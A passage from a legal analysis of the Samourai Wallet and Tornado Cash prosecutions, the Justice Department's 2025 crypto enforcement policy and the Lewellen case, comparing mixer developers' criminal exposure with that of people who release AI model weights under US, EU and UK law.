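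Prosecutors obtained the indictment about six months after the call. They didn't tell the defence about the call until 1 April 2025, after the defence had specifically asked for such material. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defendant. Defence lawyers said they should have received it within two weeks of the indictment. They argued that it might have changed the bail decision that had confined Rodriguez to his home for nearly a year, or persuaded the court to hear an early motion to dismiss. They asked for a hearing and raised the possibility of dismissal.

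CoinDesk's *Samourai Wallet Prosecutors Say Delayed FinCEN Disclosure Wasn’t a Brady Violation* (2025) reports the government's reply. Prosecutors said the FinCEN employees had given "individual, informal and caveated opinions", and that the *Brady* rule covers facts, not legal opinions. They added that they had disclosed the call seven months before trial, which left the defence ample time to use it. On bail, they said most of their case concerned the money laundering charge, which the call did not affect.

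The defence called the distinction between official and individual opinions "sophistry". The two employees had interpreted FinCEN's guidance exactly as Samourai's founders had in public, so their opinion supported the founders' claim to have acted in good faith. That is a fair use of the evidence, because the call could show that the founders' reading was reasonable. It could not have been why they adopted that reading, since they did not know of the call while they were running Samourai.

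L33tz went further and wrongly argued that the laundering charge should also fail if Samourai was not a money transmitter, because software projects have no duty to run anti-money-laundering checks. Prosecutors cited the lack of such checks as evidence, but they charged the founders with conspiring to carry out transactions designed to hide criminal proceeds. A person can commit that crime without being a financial business, for example by buying a car to hide a cousin's robbery money. So even if the founders had completely won the custody argument, they would still have faced the laundering charge, which carried a 20-year maximum.

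### Invitations to criminals

Whirlpool mixed a donor's coins the same way as a thief's, so nobody could tell from its code which of them the founders had hoped to attract. Prosecutors relied on what the two men wrote to other people.

On Dread, a forum about illegal online markets, someone asked for secure ways to clean "dirty BTC" and never get caught. Hill recommended Whirlpool as "a much better option" than a competitor, according to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025). After hackers broke into a large social media platform in July 2020, the founders tracked the proceeds in real time, and Rodriguez publicly encouraged the hackers to "feed" them into Whirlpool, according to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service plead guilty* (2025). When the hackers chose a different mixer, he and Hill expressed disappointment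 on social media.

The developers sent potential investors material that listed "Dark/Grey Market participants" as a source of revenue. In a private message in August 2020, Hill wrote that Samourai was "entirely focused" on resisting censorship and on the "black/grey circular economy". When someone asked Rodriguez on WhatsApp what mixing meant, he called it "money laundering for bitcoin".

Some of the evidence was much weaker than this. In June 2022, Rodriguez replied to a post about sanctions evasion by welcoming "new Russian oligarch Samourai Wallet users", which reads at least partly as a provocation. Prosecutors also quoted Samourai's promise that Ricochet would "stump the blacklists". L33tz points out that exchanges sometimes close the accounts of law-abiding people who use privacy tools, so an honest customer might want Ricochet too.

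The reply on Dread is harder to explain away, because the person asking had said that the money was dirty and Hill told him how to clean it. With the hackers, Rodriguez knew about a particular crime and asked for the proceeds. In both cases the founders not only knew that criminals used their tool but wanted their business, which puts them at the highest level of intent, purpose. Storm, by contrast, had reacted with dismay to the largest theft to reach Tornado Cash.

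Samourai's founders left much better evidence of criminal intent than Tornado Cash's did, although the share of criminal money sent through Samourai was apparently smaller. Prosecutors eventually traced about $237 million in criminal proceeds through Samourai, less than 12% of the $2 billion or more that users sent through it. In Storm's trial, a government expert put the equivalent figure for Tornado Cash at about half. Mixing makes tracing difficult, so the true share for Samourai may have been higher. A person who published an AI model and recommended it on a fraud forum would give prosecutors the same kind of evidence of intent, whatever the model's code and weights could show about its purpose.

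### Twenty-five years or five

*Samourai Wallet Developers Plead Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission*, by L33tz, reports that the founders reaffirmed their not-guilty pleas only a week before changing them. By then, Storm's trial had reached closing arguments, according to DL News' *Samourai Wallet devs plead guilty to money-transmitting charge*, but the jury had not yet reached a verdict.

Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty to the Section 1960 conspiracy charge, and the government dropped the laundering conspiracy charge. Money Laundering News (2025) dates Rodriguez's plea to 29 July and Hill's to 30 July, but the official announcement gives 30 July for both.

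| Item | Figure | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum prison term before the plea | 25 years | 20 for the laundering conspiracy and 5 for the Section 1960 conspiracy |
| Maximum prison term after the plea | 5 years | The Section 1960 conspiracy alone |
| Forfeiture order | $237,832,360.55 | Criminal proceeds traced through Samourai |
| Forfeiture paid | $6,367,139.69 | Fees that Samourai had earned |
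| Fines | $250,000 each | Part of each man's sentence |
| Prison sentences | 5 years and 4 years | Rodriguez and Hill respectively |

A defendant can believe that the law is on his side and still plead guilty because the odds at trial are too poor. Suppose he expects 25 years, the combined maximum, if he loses and none if he wins. With a 20% chance of losing, he faces five years on average, which is the most he could get under the developers' plea deal. Sentences rarely reach the combined maximum, so suppose instead that losing would mean 12 years. Pleading guilty would then be better on average if he thought his chance of losing was above 42%.

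Rodriguez and Hill would have faced the same five-year maximum as under their plea if a jury had split over them as Storm's jury did a week later. But they could not count on a deadlock, especially after what they had written to hackers and launderers.

#### What they admitted

Both men admitted in court that they kept operating Samourai after learning that criminal money was moving through it, according to Bitcoin Magazine. CryptoSlate's *Samourai Wallet founders plead guilty to unlicensed money transmission* reports that when the judge pressed Rodriguez to describe his crime in his own words, Rodriguez said his role at the firm had given him knowledge of what users were doing. The Perkins Coie lawyers confirm that the pleas were under (b)(1)(C), the provision on criminal funds. The founders therefore admitted to more than a failure to register. They also had to accept that Samourai was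 a money transmitting business, which they had disputed.

The developers did not admit to money laundering, although officials often described the case that way. Nicolas Roos, who led the prosecutors' office, said the sentences sent a message about "laundering known criminal proceeds". According to L33tz, prosecutors first mentioned proceeds from murder-for-hire schemes and a child pornography site in their sentencing papers, after the pleas, so no jury examined those claims.

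The forfeiture order was much larger than the founders' earnings because it covered all the property involved in the crime, including users' money. The founders paid $6.4 million, less than 3% of the order, and the government accepted this as satisfying it. They also lost the samouraiwallet.com domain and the app's listing in Google's store.

#### The sentences

Both men asked for a sentence of time served. Prosecutors asked for five years, saying the crimes were "not predicated on a regulatory lapse" but on a wish to help criminals launder money. L33tz complained that prosecutors were arguing the charge they had dropped. But American judges may consider conduct behind a dropped charge at sentencing, as long as the sentence does not exceed the maximum for the crime of conviction. The plea lowered that maximum to five years, although the judge could still consider the developers' invitations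 to criminals.

Judge Denise Cote sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison on 6 November 2025 and Hill to four years on 19 November, and ordered three years of supervised release for each. Reason reports that she called Rodriguez's conduct "very serious, anti-social criminal behavior". According to CoinDesk (2025), she also told him that she had a "troubling reaction" to the letter he wrote to the court before sentencing, and that the maximum sentence was necessary to deter him and others. Hill had written to her that he regretted how they marketed the service.

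### The pardon campaign

Supporters started a petition for President Trump to pardon both men. He had already pardoned Ross Ulbricht, who created the illegal online market Silk Road, and Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Gizmodo (2025) compared the Samourai sentences with Zhao's four-month sentence for failing to run adequate anti-money-laundering controls. Binance held its customers' money and had far more control over it than Samourai had over its users' money. The comparison makes the Samourai sentences look harsh, but it leaves out the developers' offers to hackers.

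On 15 December 2025, a reporter asked Trump about Rodriguez. Trump said, "I've heard about it, I'll look at it," and told Attorney General Pam Bondi to examine the case, according to The Block's *Trump to review pardon for Samourai Wallet co-founder Keonne Rodriguez* (2025). Rodriguez was due to report to a federal prison camp in West Virginia four days later.

He was still in prison in May 2026, when he wrote that his chances of a pardon were very slim. He asked the public for donations because he and his wife owed more than $2 million in legal costs, on top of his fine, according to Cryptoast's *« Nous avons désespérément besoin de votre aide »* (2026). The prison service expects to release him on 2 October 2030. A pardon would end his sentence early, but it would not settle for other developers whether a non-custodial tool can be a money transmitting business.

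### What the pleas decided

The guilty pleas did not settle that question either. They bind only Rodriguez and Hill, who also gave up the right to appeal any sentence of 60 months or less, according to The Defiant's *Samourai Wallet Founders Plead Guilty, Agree to $237 Million Forfeiture*. That was the maximum, so the waiver covered any prison term Cote could impose. A higher court is therefore unlikely to consider the government's theory in their case.

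The Perkins Coie lawyers think the Samourai and Tornado Cash prosecutions reflect a broader theory that people who run such services have a duty to prevent misuse. Prosecutors may well hold that theory, but the Samourai pleas are poor support for it. Rodriguez and Hill did much more than fail to prevent misuse, so we can infer little from their case about a developer who knows that criminals use a tool but has never encouraged them.

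The pleas mainly show what prosecutors can achieve with a disputed charge. Prosecutors closed the service, obtained two prison sentences and collected more than $6 million without having to persuade a court that custody was irrelevant. FinCEN's published guidance, advice from lawyers and the private agreement of FinCEN's staff did not give the founders enough confidence to go to trial. Any developer who faced a disputed five-year charge alongside a 20-year one would be under similar pressure to plead guilty, and that could include someone who had published an AI model.

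## What did the Justice Department's 2025 policy change?

In April 2025, three months before Roman Storm's trial, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors to stop regulating cryptocurrency through criminal cases. In August, two weeks after the verdict, a senior official made a further promise to developers of decentralised software. Neither statement ended the case against Storm, as prosecutors dropped one of their theories, tried him on the rest, and in March 2026 asked to retry him.

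### The Blanche memo

Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, sent the memo, titled "Ending Regulation by Prosecution", to the department's staff on 7 April. In it, he accused the Biden administration of a "reckless strategy" and said he wanted regulators, not prosecutors, to supervise the industry. *DOJ Announces Policy Ending "Regulation by Prosecution" of Digital Assets*, by Cohen, Wible and colleagues, quotes his order to stop bringing cases that have the effect of "superimposing regulatory frameworks on digital assets".

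Blanche wrote that the department would no longer target exchanges, mixing services or offline wallets "for the acts of their end users or unwitting violations of regulations". This offered Storm some hope, because other people had stolen the money that passed through Tornado Cash. But the same sentence made an exception for investigations that matched the department's remaining priorities.

Those broad priorities included investment scams, theft of customers' funds, the hacking of exchanges, and the use of cryptocurrency in drug trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, according to DeFi Education Fund's *DOJ Issues Memo Calling for the End of "Regulation by Prosecution"* (2025). Hunton's *Department of Justice Changes Course on Digital Assets* also lists crimes by parties under US sanctions. The law firm quotes Blanche as saying that the department would go after the criminal groups themselves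 but "will not pursue actions against the platforms that these enterprises utilize".

Both halves of that instruction apply to a mixer used by North Korean hackers, because the hackers are a priority and the mixer is a platform they use. Prosecutors can follow both halves only if they can tell a person who runs such a platform from a person who has joined in the hackers' business, and Storm's jury had trouble making that distinction.

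Blanche also disbanded the National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team, a specialist unit in Washington. He told prosecutors to close investigations that conflicted with the new policy and said his office would review ongoing cases. The law firm Pillsbury said the practical effect on prosecutions might be limited.

### Registration offences and criminal funds

The memo told prosecutors in cryptocurrency cases not to charge what Blanche called "regulatory violations" unless they had evidence that the defendant knew of the licensing or registration requirement and wilfully broke it. This instruction covers Section 1960(b)(1)(A) and (B), which deal with state licences and federal registration, as well as breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act and several registration offences under securities and commodities law. The DeFi Education Fund says that exceptions need the deputy attorney general's approval,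 which it thinks gives the policy "some teeth".

Under the policy, prosecutors bringing charges under (A) should prove more than the statute requires, since ignorance of the licence requirement is no defence under the statute. They should not charge an owner who had never heard of the requirement, but they could still charge one who didn't register because she wanted to save money, even though her lawyer had told her to.

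Developers of non-custodial tools usually fall between these two, because they know that a registration rule exists but think it does not apply to them. The DeFi Education Fund believes that the policy protects anyone who relied in good faith on FinCEN's 2019 guidance. Norris, Wenthold and colleagues (2026), the lawyers for Michael Lewellen, a Texas developer who is suing the department, are less confident. They argue in *Opening Brief of Appellant Michael Lewellen* that a developer who knows the government's reading of the law and still does not register could count as acting wilfully. The DeFi Education Fund seems to have the better argument, because a person can know what prosecutors think and honestly believe they are wrong. A developer would still have to convince a jury that her belief was honest.

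In a footnote, Blanche excluded (C), the provision on criminal funds, from the policy. The exclusion makes sense because knowingly transmitting stolen money is worse than neglecting paperwork. But it left open the dispute over whether a Section 1960 offence requires custody of the funds. In Storm's case, Judge Failla had ruled that control is "not a necessary requirement" of the offence, and Norris and colleagues complain that Blanche could have rejected this reading but did not.

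The footnote allowed Storm's trial to go ahead. When prosecutors dropped the registration theory on 15 May, they told the court that the rest of the case was consistent with the "letter and spirit" of the memo. Dropping the theory made Count Two harder to prove, because showing that the founders had failed to register was no longer enough. It did not change the sentence Storm faced, since both theories belonged to the same count.

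### Galeotti's promise to developers

On 21 August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, spoke at a cryptocurrency summit in Jackson, Wyoming. "Our view is that merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime," he said, according to MLex's *US DOJ official clarifies US stance on money transmitter charges* (2025). He also described the law as technology neutral, which presumably means that whether software is decentralised doesn't affect whether a crime has been committed.

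Galeotti repeated the wilfulness rule for (A) and (B), as WilmerHale's *DOJ Signals Approach to Digital Assets* (2025) reports. He went further than Blanche by also limiting charges under (C). According to the version of WilmerHale's alert on Mondaq, the department would decline new (C) charges against developers who had no criminal intent and whose tools are truly decentralised, only enable transactions between users, and give no third party custody or control of users' assets.

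Neither of the 2025 cases clearly meets these conditions:

| Condition | Tornado Cash | Samourai Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Truly decentralised | Disputed: nobody could change the pools, but the founders ran a website and worked on the relay system | Hard to argue, since every Whirlpool round needed the founders' server |
| Only enables transactions between users | Arguable | Arguable |
| No third party has custody or control | Probably met, since only users held their secret notes | Probably met, since the keys stayed on users' phones |
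| No criminal intent | Disputed: jurors could not agree on the laundering charge | Not met, given the founders' invitations to criminals |

The custody condition matters most to the industry. Prosecutors had argued in both cases that custody was irrelevant, but Galeotti now treated it as one of the facts that would decide whether they brought a charge. His concession applied only to future charging decisions, and the department did not withdraw its legal argument. According to Norris and colleagues, prosecutors were still defending Storm's conviction in November 2025 by arguing that Section 1960 does not require control.

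Lawyers disagreed about how much the Justice Department official had promised in his talk. Fallon, McNeily and colleagues (2025), in *DOJ Official Addresses DeFi Platform Developer Liability Under Money Transmission Statute*, told clients that the department would no longer pursue Section 1960 charges against developers of decentralised trading platforms. Bitcoin Magazine's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* argued that the talk changed very little.

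The sceptical reading fits the conditions more closely, mainly because of the phrase "ill-intent". If it means wanting criminals to succeed, the promise would protect a developer who is dismayed to learn that thieves use her tool but keeps working on it. If knowing about the thieves is enough, the promise adds little, since (C) already requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the funds were criminal or intended for crime. WilmerHale's lawyers seem to have expected knowledge to be enough. They warned that the department was still interested in people who knew of criminal proceeds, and they recommended robust compliance and monitoring, though the author of an immutable contract may have no means of doing either.

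### Why a defendant cannot rely on the policy

If a prosecutor ignores the memo and charges a developer who has never heard of the registration rules, the developer can complain to the prosecutor's superiors, who may well drop the case. But she cannot normally get a judge to dismiss it for violating the memo. Blanche wrote that he was imposing the limits "as a matter of discretion" and that the law did not require them.

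Courts seldom enforce rules of this kind against the government. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), tax agents recorded conversations with a man suspected of bribery without the prior approval their agency's manual required. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the recordings because neither the Constitution nor a statute required that approval.

If a later attorney general withdraws the policy, prosecutors could also charge people who acted while it was in force. They generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so a developer who publishes a mixer in December 2026 could be charged until December 2031, almost three years into the next president's term.

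A prosecuted developer's one remaining argument would be that she reasonably relied on an official's assurance that her conduct was lawful, a defense courts sometimes accept. Galeotti's statement that writing code "is not a crime" comes closer to such an assurance than anything in Blanche's memo. But he said this only of people without ill intent, so she would probably still have to argue about her intent, possibly before a jury.

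### The decision to retry Storm

Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, asked to retry Storm on the laundering and sanctions counts. Storm's supporters had hoped the new policy would end the case. The DeFi Education Fund had read Blanche's memo as a commitment to pursue people who misuse a technology rather than its developers, and so had called for a review of ongoing prosecutions.

The government can answer that it never promised to drop charges like these. Blanche restricted regulatory charges, and laundering and sanctions offences are not regulatory as he used the term. Galeotti spoke about new charges under (C), while the two counts date from 2023 and rest on other statutes. The alleged conduct also falls within the priorities Blanche kept. Prosecutors say Storm knowingly helped criminals conceal more than $1 billion in stolen cryptocurrency, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October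 retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

That reading of the two statements is correct, but it answers the passage about end users less convincingly, because prosecutors' evidence of Storm's part in the laundering is largely that he kept running and improving a tool after he learned who was using it. After prosecutors relied on that continued work at the April 2026 hearing, Patrick Wilson, general counsel of the Solana Policy Institute, called their argument "alarming". According to Protos, he said that once enough criminals use a non-custodial tool, "even otherwise lawful activity can be recast as illegitimate".

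The retrial therefore fits the policy only if Storm agreed to help hide stolen money, which the first jury could not settle. Blanche told prosecutors to pursue that kind of defendant. If Storm only tolerated the thieves, prosecutors are asking a second jury to punish him for the acts of his end users. The policy leaves prosecutors to judge for themselves which he did before any jury decides.

### A developer asks for a ruling in advance

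Michael Lewellen has tried to get an answer without risking arrest. He wrote Pharos, a crowdfunding tool with privacy features that hide who gave what. Suppose a village needs 20 ether for a new roof by 1 June. Donors send ether to an immutable smart contract. If donations reach 20 ether by the deadline, the contract pays the village and sends Lewellen a fee. Otherwise, it refunds the donors. Lewellen would run a website for the tool but could never access the donations.

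He says he cannot register as a money transmitter because he would have no way to collect the information about donors that registered businesses must report. He does not intend to move criminal money, but anyone could start a campaign, and his lawyers see a high probability that someone will eventually misuse the tool. They point out that prosecutors regularly ask judges to tell jurors about wilful blindness when they cannot prove actual knowledge, and did so in the Bitcoin Fog case.

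In January 2025 Lewellen sued the attorney general, asking a federal court in Texas to declare that publishing Pharos would not break the law. The government asked the court to dismiss the suit. Its lawyers said they "cannot disclaim an intent to prosecute" because they had too little information about Pharos.

Chief Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed the case, now called *Lewellen v. Bondi*, on 25 March 2026. In his *Opinion & Order* (2026), he found that Lewellen lacked standing, the right to bring the suit, because he had not shown a credible threat of prosecution. O'Connor described the "core conduct" in the Storm and Samourai cases as money laundering, whereas Lewellen planned to run a business and said he would not knowingly transfer criminal funds. "Similarity of the tools does not establish similarity of conduct," O'Connor wrote.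 He added that Blanche had ruled out prosecutions in "the exact scenario" that worried Lewellen. He did not decide whether Section 1960 covers Pharos.

O'Connor's reasoning has two weaknesses. Storm, Rodriguez and Hill all stand convicted of conspiracy to violate Section 1960, the statute that Lewellen fears, and none of money laundering. O'Connor also quoted Blanche's promise about end users without the exception that followed it. His point about the evidence was stronger, since prosecutors in both earlier cases had relied heavily on what the founders knew about criminal users. Nobody has charged a developer whose tool had no known criminal users.

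Lewellen appealed to the Fifth Circuit in April. By the time his lawyers filed their brief on 1 July, Blanche, who wrote the memo, had become acting attorney general and therefore the defendant in the appeal. The brief objects to O'Connor's use of the memo because courts judge standing as of the day a suit begins, and Blanche issued the memo about three months after Lewellen sued. It also cites earlier Fifth Circuit decisions that gave "heavy weight" to an authority's refusal to rule out enforcement.

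The Fifth Circuit had apparently not ruled by early October 2026. If Lewellen wins, the case will probably return to O'Connor, who would have to consider whether someone can transmit money without controlling it. If he loses, developers in his position will have to either withhold their software or publish it and hope the policy lasts.

### The failed attempt to change the law

Congress could give developers the lasting protection that the department's policy does not. The main proposal is the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which its supporters put into a much larger bill, the CLARITY Act. Broadly, the proposal would not treat developers or service providers as money transmitters if they cannot move users' assets without someone else's agreement.

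On that test, the makers of Tornado Cash, Samourai Wallet and Pharos would all have a strong defence to a charge of unlicensed money transmission, though how strong would depend on the drafting. Section 1960 has its own broad definition of money transmitting, so if Congress changed only the definition in the registration statute, prosecutors could argue that (C) still applied to non-custodial tools. If Congress made control part of the definition in Section 1960, it would rule out charges under (A), (B) and (C) for those tools, because all three require a money transmitting business. Neither change would protect a developer from charges of laundering or sanctions violations.

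The House passed a version of the CLARITY Act in 2025. On 15 September 2026, the Senate voted on whether to take up its own version, but the bill fell well short of the 60 votes it needed to proceed. WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports 49 senators in favour and 50 against, including every Democrat and four Republicans. National Law Review's *Senate Fails to Advance CLARITY Act* reports 50 in favour and 49 against.

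The vote is weak evidence of what senators think about protecting developers. The bill was more than 600 pages long, and most of the public debate was about other parts of it. Opponents thought its rules were too lenient on the industry, and critics objected that it would give most of the oversight to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a much smaller agency than the Securities and Exchange Commission. A narrower bill on developers might attract some of the senators who voted no. In 2024, Ron Wyden, a Democrat, joined Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, in expressing "grave concerns" about the department's reading of Section 1960.

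One of the four Republicans, Thom Tillis, entered a motion that lets the Senate reconsider the bill. After the November 2026 elections, the current Congress will have only a few weeks to pass it before the term ends in early January and the bill lapses. The House would also have to agree to the Senate's changes. National Law Review calls the CLARITY Act "effectively dead" in the near term and expects more progress from the two market regulators. Their rules could settle how companies sell and trade cryptocurrency, but neither agency can rewrite Section 1960.

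## How does publishing model weights differ from running a mixer?

Prosecutors built both mixer cases largely on what the founders did after releasing their software: they ran servers and websites, wrote upgrades and sent messages. A person who publishes model weights may do none of this. She can upload a file and never touch it again, while thousands of other people run their own copies.

The table compares the two mixers with the simplest kind of release, uploading a file. Many people who release weights do more than that, and some of them look much more like the mixer defendants.

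| Fact | Tornado Cash | Samourai Wallet | Weights uploaded and left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing operation | Founders ran a website and worked on the relay system | Founders' server arranged every Whirlpool round | None; a hosting site serves the downloads |
| Power to change the product | Not the pools, but the website and much of the relay system | Full power over the servers | New versions only; existing copies stay as they are |
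| Fees from use | None, though the founders held and sold TORN | A flat fee to enter a pool | None |
| Knowledge of particular crimes | Storm knew of the Ronin theft and kept working | Founders tracked a hack and asked for the proceeds | Usually none until after the crime |
| Marketing | Washing-machine T-shirts | Advice and invitations to criminals | Usually test scores and ordinary uses |
| Lawful use | At most about half, if the prosecution's expert was right | Prosecutors traced less than 12% to crime | Nobody can measure it |
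| Duty to register | Prosecutors alleged one, then dropped the theory | Prosecutors alleged one; FinCEN staff doubted it | No licence needed, though some large developers must file with regulators |

### Operation, control and fees

Storm's continuing work on the service helped prosecutors present him as running a business. According to a commentary on Mondaq, they argued that he operated Tornado Cash by "deploying, updating, promoting, and maintaining it". A laboratory that uploads weights and does nothing further has deployed a model and perhaps promoted it, but has not updated or maintained it. The user runs the model, supplying the computer, electricity and instructions.

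Few laboratories stop work on a model once they have uploaded it. They fix faults, answer questions and publish new versions. Each of these is a new act, and a prosecutor could ask what the laboratory knew at the time. If a laboratory learns in March that a named gang is using its model to write ransomware, and in June publishes a version that writes better code, the June release looks more like Storm's continued work on Tornado Cash than the original upload did.

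A defendant's power to change a product matters because jurors can point to something she could have done. Storm's jury heard that the founders could have changed the relay system's code to deter laundering. A developer who releases model weights cannot change the copies on other people's machines. She could have tested the model more carefully, trained it to refuse more requests or kept the weights private, but only before release, when she knew least about who would misuse it.

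This difference would not have been a complete defence to the Section 1960 charge in Storm's case, because Judge Failla held that the statute does not require control. It would mainly help someone who releases weights argue that they never intended the crime.

A laboratory earns no fee from free weights, but it may gain reputation or paying customers for its other products. Prosecutors could make a similar point about Storm, who charged users nothing but profited from TORN. They could also point out that large criminal deposits made Tornado Cash better at hiding everyone else's money. That argument doesn't carry over to AI models, because a fraudster's copy of a model doesn't improve anyone else's copy.

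### Knowledge, marketing and lawful use

The stolen Ronin money moved on a public ledger, and the FBI named the thieves. Storm could read about the theft and still decide what to do next. A model running on a private computer leaves no public trace, so its releaser will normally hear about a crime from the police or the press after it is over. Even after hearing about it, she can't refuse further requests, because users don't send them to her.

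Experts could also use the ledger to estimate how much of each mixer's volume was criminal. Hosting sites can count a model's downloads, but a download may go to a hospital, a fraudster or someone who never opens the file. Most use of general-purpose models is probably lawful, since they do things like translate letters and write ordinary code, but neither side at a trial could reliably estimate the lawful share.

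A high share of lawful use makes criminal intent harder to infer, especially if the supplier treats all users alike. Just Security's guide argues that a business is unlikely to appear to intend to help criminals if it gives them the same service as its other customers. But Samourai's founders singled out criminals, so it helped them little that prosecutors could trace only a small part of the money to crime.

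Releasers' advertising will often be ambiguous. Some people call a model "uncensored" when it rarely refuses requests, and a crime novelist or a security tester may have honest reasons to want one. A prosecutor would learn more from where the releaser advertised the model and how she answered people who said they planned to commit fraud than from that word.

### Four example releasers

A laboratory that uploads model weights and does nothing further is closest to the position Storm would have been in if he had left Tornado Cash in 2020, when the founders gave up their power over the main pools. It does not resemble the actual position of Storm or the Samourai founders. Even Storm's prosecutors accepted that merely creating Tornado Cash was not a crime.

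**A laboratory that publishes the weights and also sells access to the model on its own servers** is closer to Samourai, because its machines take part in every hosted job and it earns money each time. It has more control than Samourai's founders had, since it can read a request, refuse it and close the account. If staff notice that a customer is generating thousands of fake bank emails and they keep serving him, they know about a particular crime in progress, although they haven't invited him as Rodriguez invited the hackers. Closing his account wouldn't affect the copies that other people have downloaded.

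**The modifier who removes safeguards and advertises the result to criminals** trains someone else's model to stop refusing requests, then recommends it on a fraud forum as a way to empty bank accounts. His intent closely resembles that of Samourai's founders, particularly Hill's when he answered the question about "dirty BTC", and the evidence of criminal purpose would be stronger against him than against the other three. But he may run no server and charge no fee, so a prosecutor who had to prove that he operated a business might struggle.

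**The maintainer of agent software who takes a fee on each run** writes the program that passes a model's instructions to a web browser, a command line or a payment system. A model needs such a program to act as an agent, but she may never have published any weights, so she is a releaser only in a loose sense. She resembles Storm because users run her software themselves while she keeps improving the version that most of them use. The fee makes her case closer to Samourai's. She must count runs to charge for them, so she may also learn which customers use the program most. If the police identify one of those customers as a thief and she keeps serving him, prosecutors could make much the same argument against her as they made against Storm over Ronin.

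### A crime peculiar to money transmission

None of the four would ordinarily be guilty of the crime behind the 2025 convictions, because Section 1960 applies only to money transmitting businesses. Subsection (b)(1)(C) makes it a crime for those businesses to move funds the defendant knows to be criminal, even if the defendant never wanted the original theft to succeed.

Congress has passed no general equivalent for software. A company that sells spreadsheet software does not commit a crime merely because it knows that some customers use it to plan frauds. To hold someone who releases model weights criminally responsible for a user's crime, prosecutors would normally turn to conspiracy or accomplice law, which generally requires that the defendant intended the crime to succeed.

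An appeal ruling against Storm could extend the meaning of "money transmitting business" to more privacy tools, but it would not bring a chatbot within Section 1960. The DeFi Education Fund overstated what an appeal court would have to decide when it warned, in a brief quoted by Crypto Valley Journal, that upholding his conviction would allow the government to prosecute "any software developer whose code is later misused".

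The maintainer could be an exception if her agents move money for customers. Suppose her program collects cryptocurrency from users, pays their suppliers and keeps 1%. Prosecutors could then argue that she runs a money transmitting business, and the dispute over custody would apply to her directly. They would charge her because of the payments, and it would hardly matter that an AI model chose the recipients.

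### Do AI statutes make unsafe release a crime?

The main AI safety statutes put duties on large developers but enforce them with financial penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing a new one, they must publish a report on it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

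SB 53 covers open-weight models. A developer that lets outsiders copy and modify a model has deployed it under the statute, just as if it had sold access through a website. But the statute does not forbid publishing weights or require a licence to do so. A company that skipped the required report would owe money, and nobody would go to prison under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar thresholds and also lacks a general exemption for open weights. Its civil penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban, and even the earlier version relied on civil penalties.

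The RAISE Act also requires large developers to register with the state, which is the nearest American parallel to FinCEN registration. But someone who fails to register a money transmitting business can go to prison under Section 1960, while New York treats a developer's failure to file as a civil matter.

Illinois' SB 315 appears to take the same approach, placing duties on the largest developers and enforcing them with civil penalties. It does not seem to make publishing weights a crime, but anyone releasing a model should check how the final text treats open models before relying on that.

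The EU AI Act relies on administrative fines, which the European Commission can impose on the provider of a general-purpose model without a criminal trial. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce the risks, whether or not it publishes the weights.

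These statutes fit the four examples poorly. They apply mainly to large laboratories, which have lawyers and strong reasons to comply, and least to the modifier, who most resembles Samourai's founders. He earns far less than $500 million, so the main duties in California and New York don't apply to him. In Europe, the Commission's guidance generally treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and removing safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that.

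### The UK offence on tools for making abuse images

Britain has gone further for one kind of model. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a child sexual abuse image-generator, punishable by up to five years in prison. The definition covers programs and "information in electronic form", which would include model weights. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone had used the tool.

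The offence applies to a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images. A person who trains an image model on abuse material to produce more of it has clearly adapted the model for that use. A laboratory that publishes a general image model has a strong argument against liability, because the possibility of misuse does not show that it made the model for that purpose. Someone who removes every safety filter but never mentions children is a harder case. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court that he adapted the model for the forbidden use rather than just to make it less restrictive.

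If the model does qualify, a person who merely possessed or supplied it has a defence if she can prove that she neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A hosting site can avoid liability for a user's upload if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, companies as well as individuals can commit the offence. Directors who consent to a company's offence can also be guilty.

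The image-generator offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. The Act became law on 29 April, but its commencement section lets the Secretary of State set the start date for England and Wales, and separate arrangements apply to Scotland and Northern Ireland. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only certain provisions began on 29 June. Ministers do not appear to have set a date for the offence since then.

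A separate set of offences covers "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images of real people. In October 2026 the Home Office issued guidance for police on these offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). Both sets of offences target tools with a particular forbidden use, so neither would easily apply to a general-purpose model that later runs a rogue agent.

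### Export controls and published weights

US export law can apply to software and technical information as well as goods, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. But the regulations generally exclude published technology and software, meaning material that the public can obtain and pass on without restrictions. Posting a file for anyone to download normally counts as publishing it.

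Under the exclusion for published information, a laboratory that may need an export licence to send controlled technology privately to a company in Shenzhen usually needs none to post the same information on a public website, even though the company can download it there. However, if the licence terms for a model's weights ban redistribution, that could weaken the releaser's claim to have published them.

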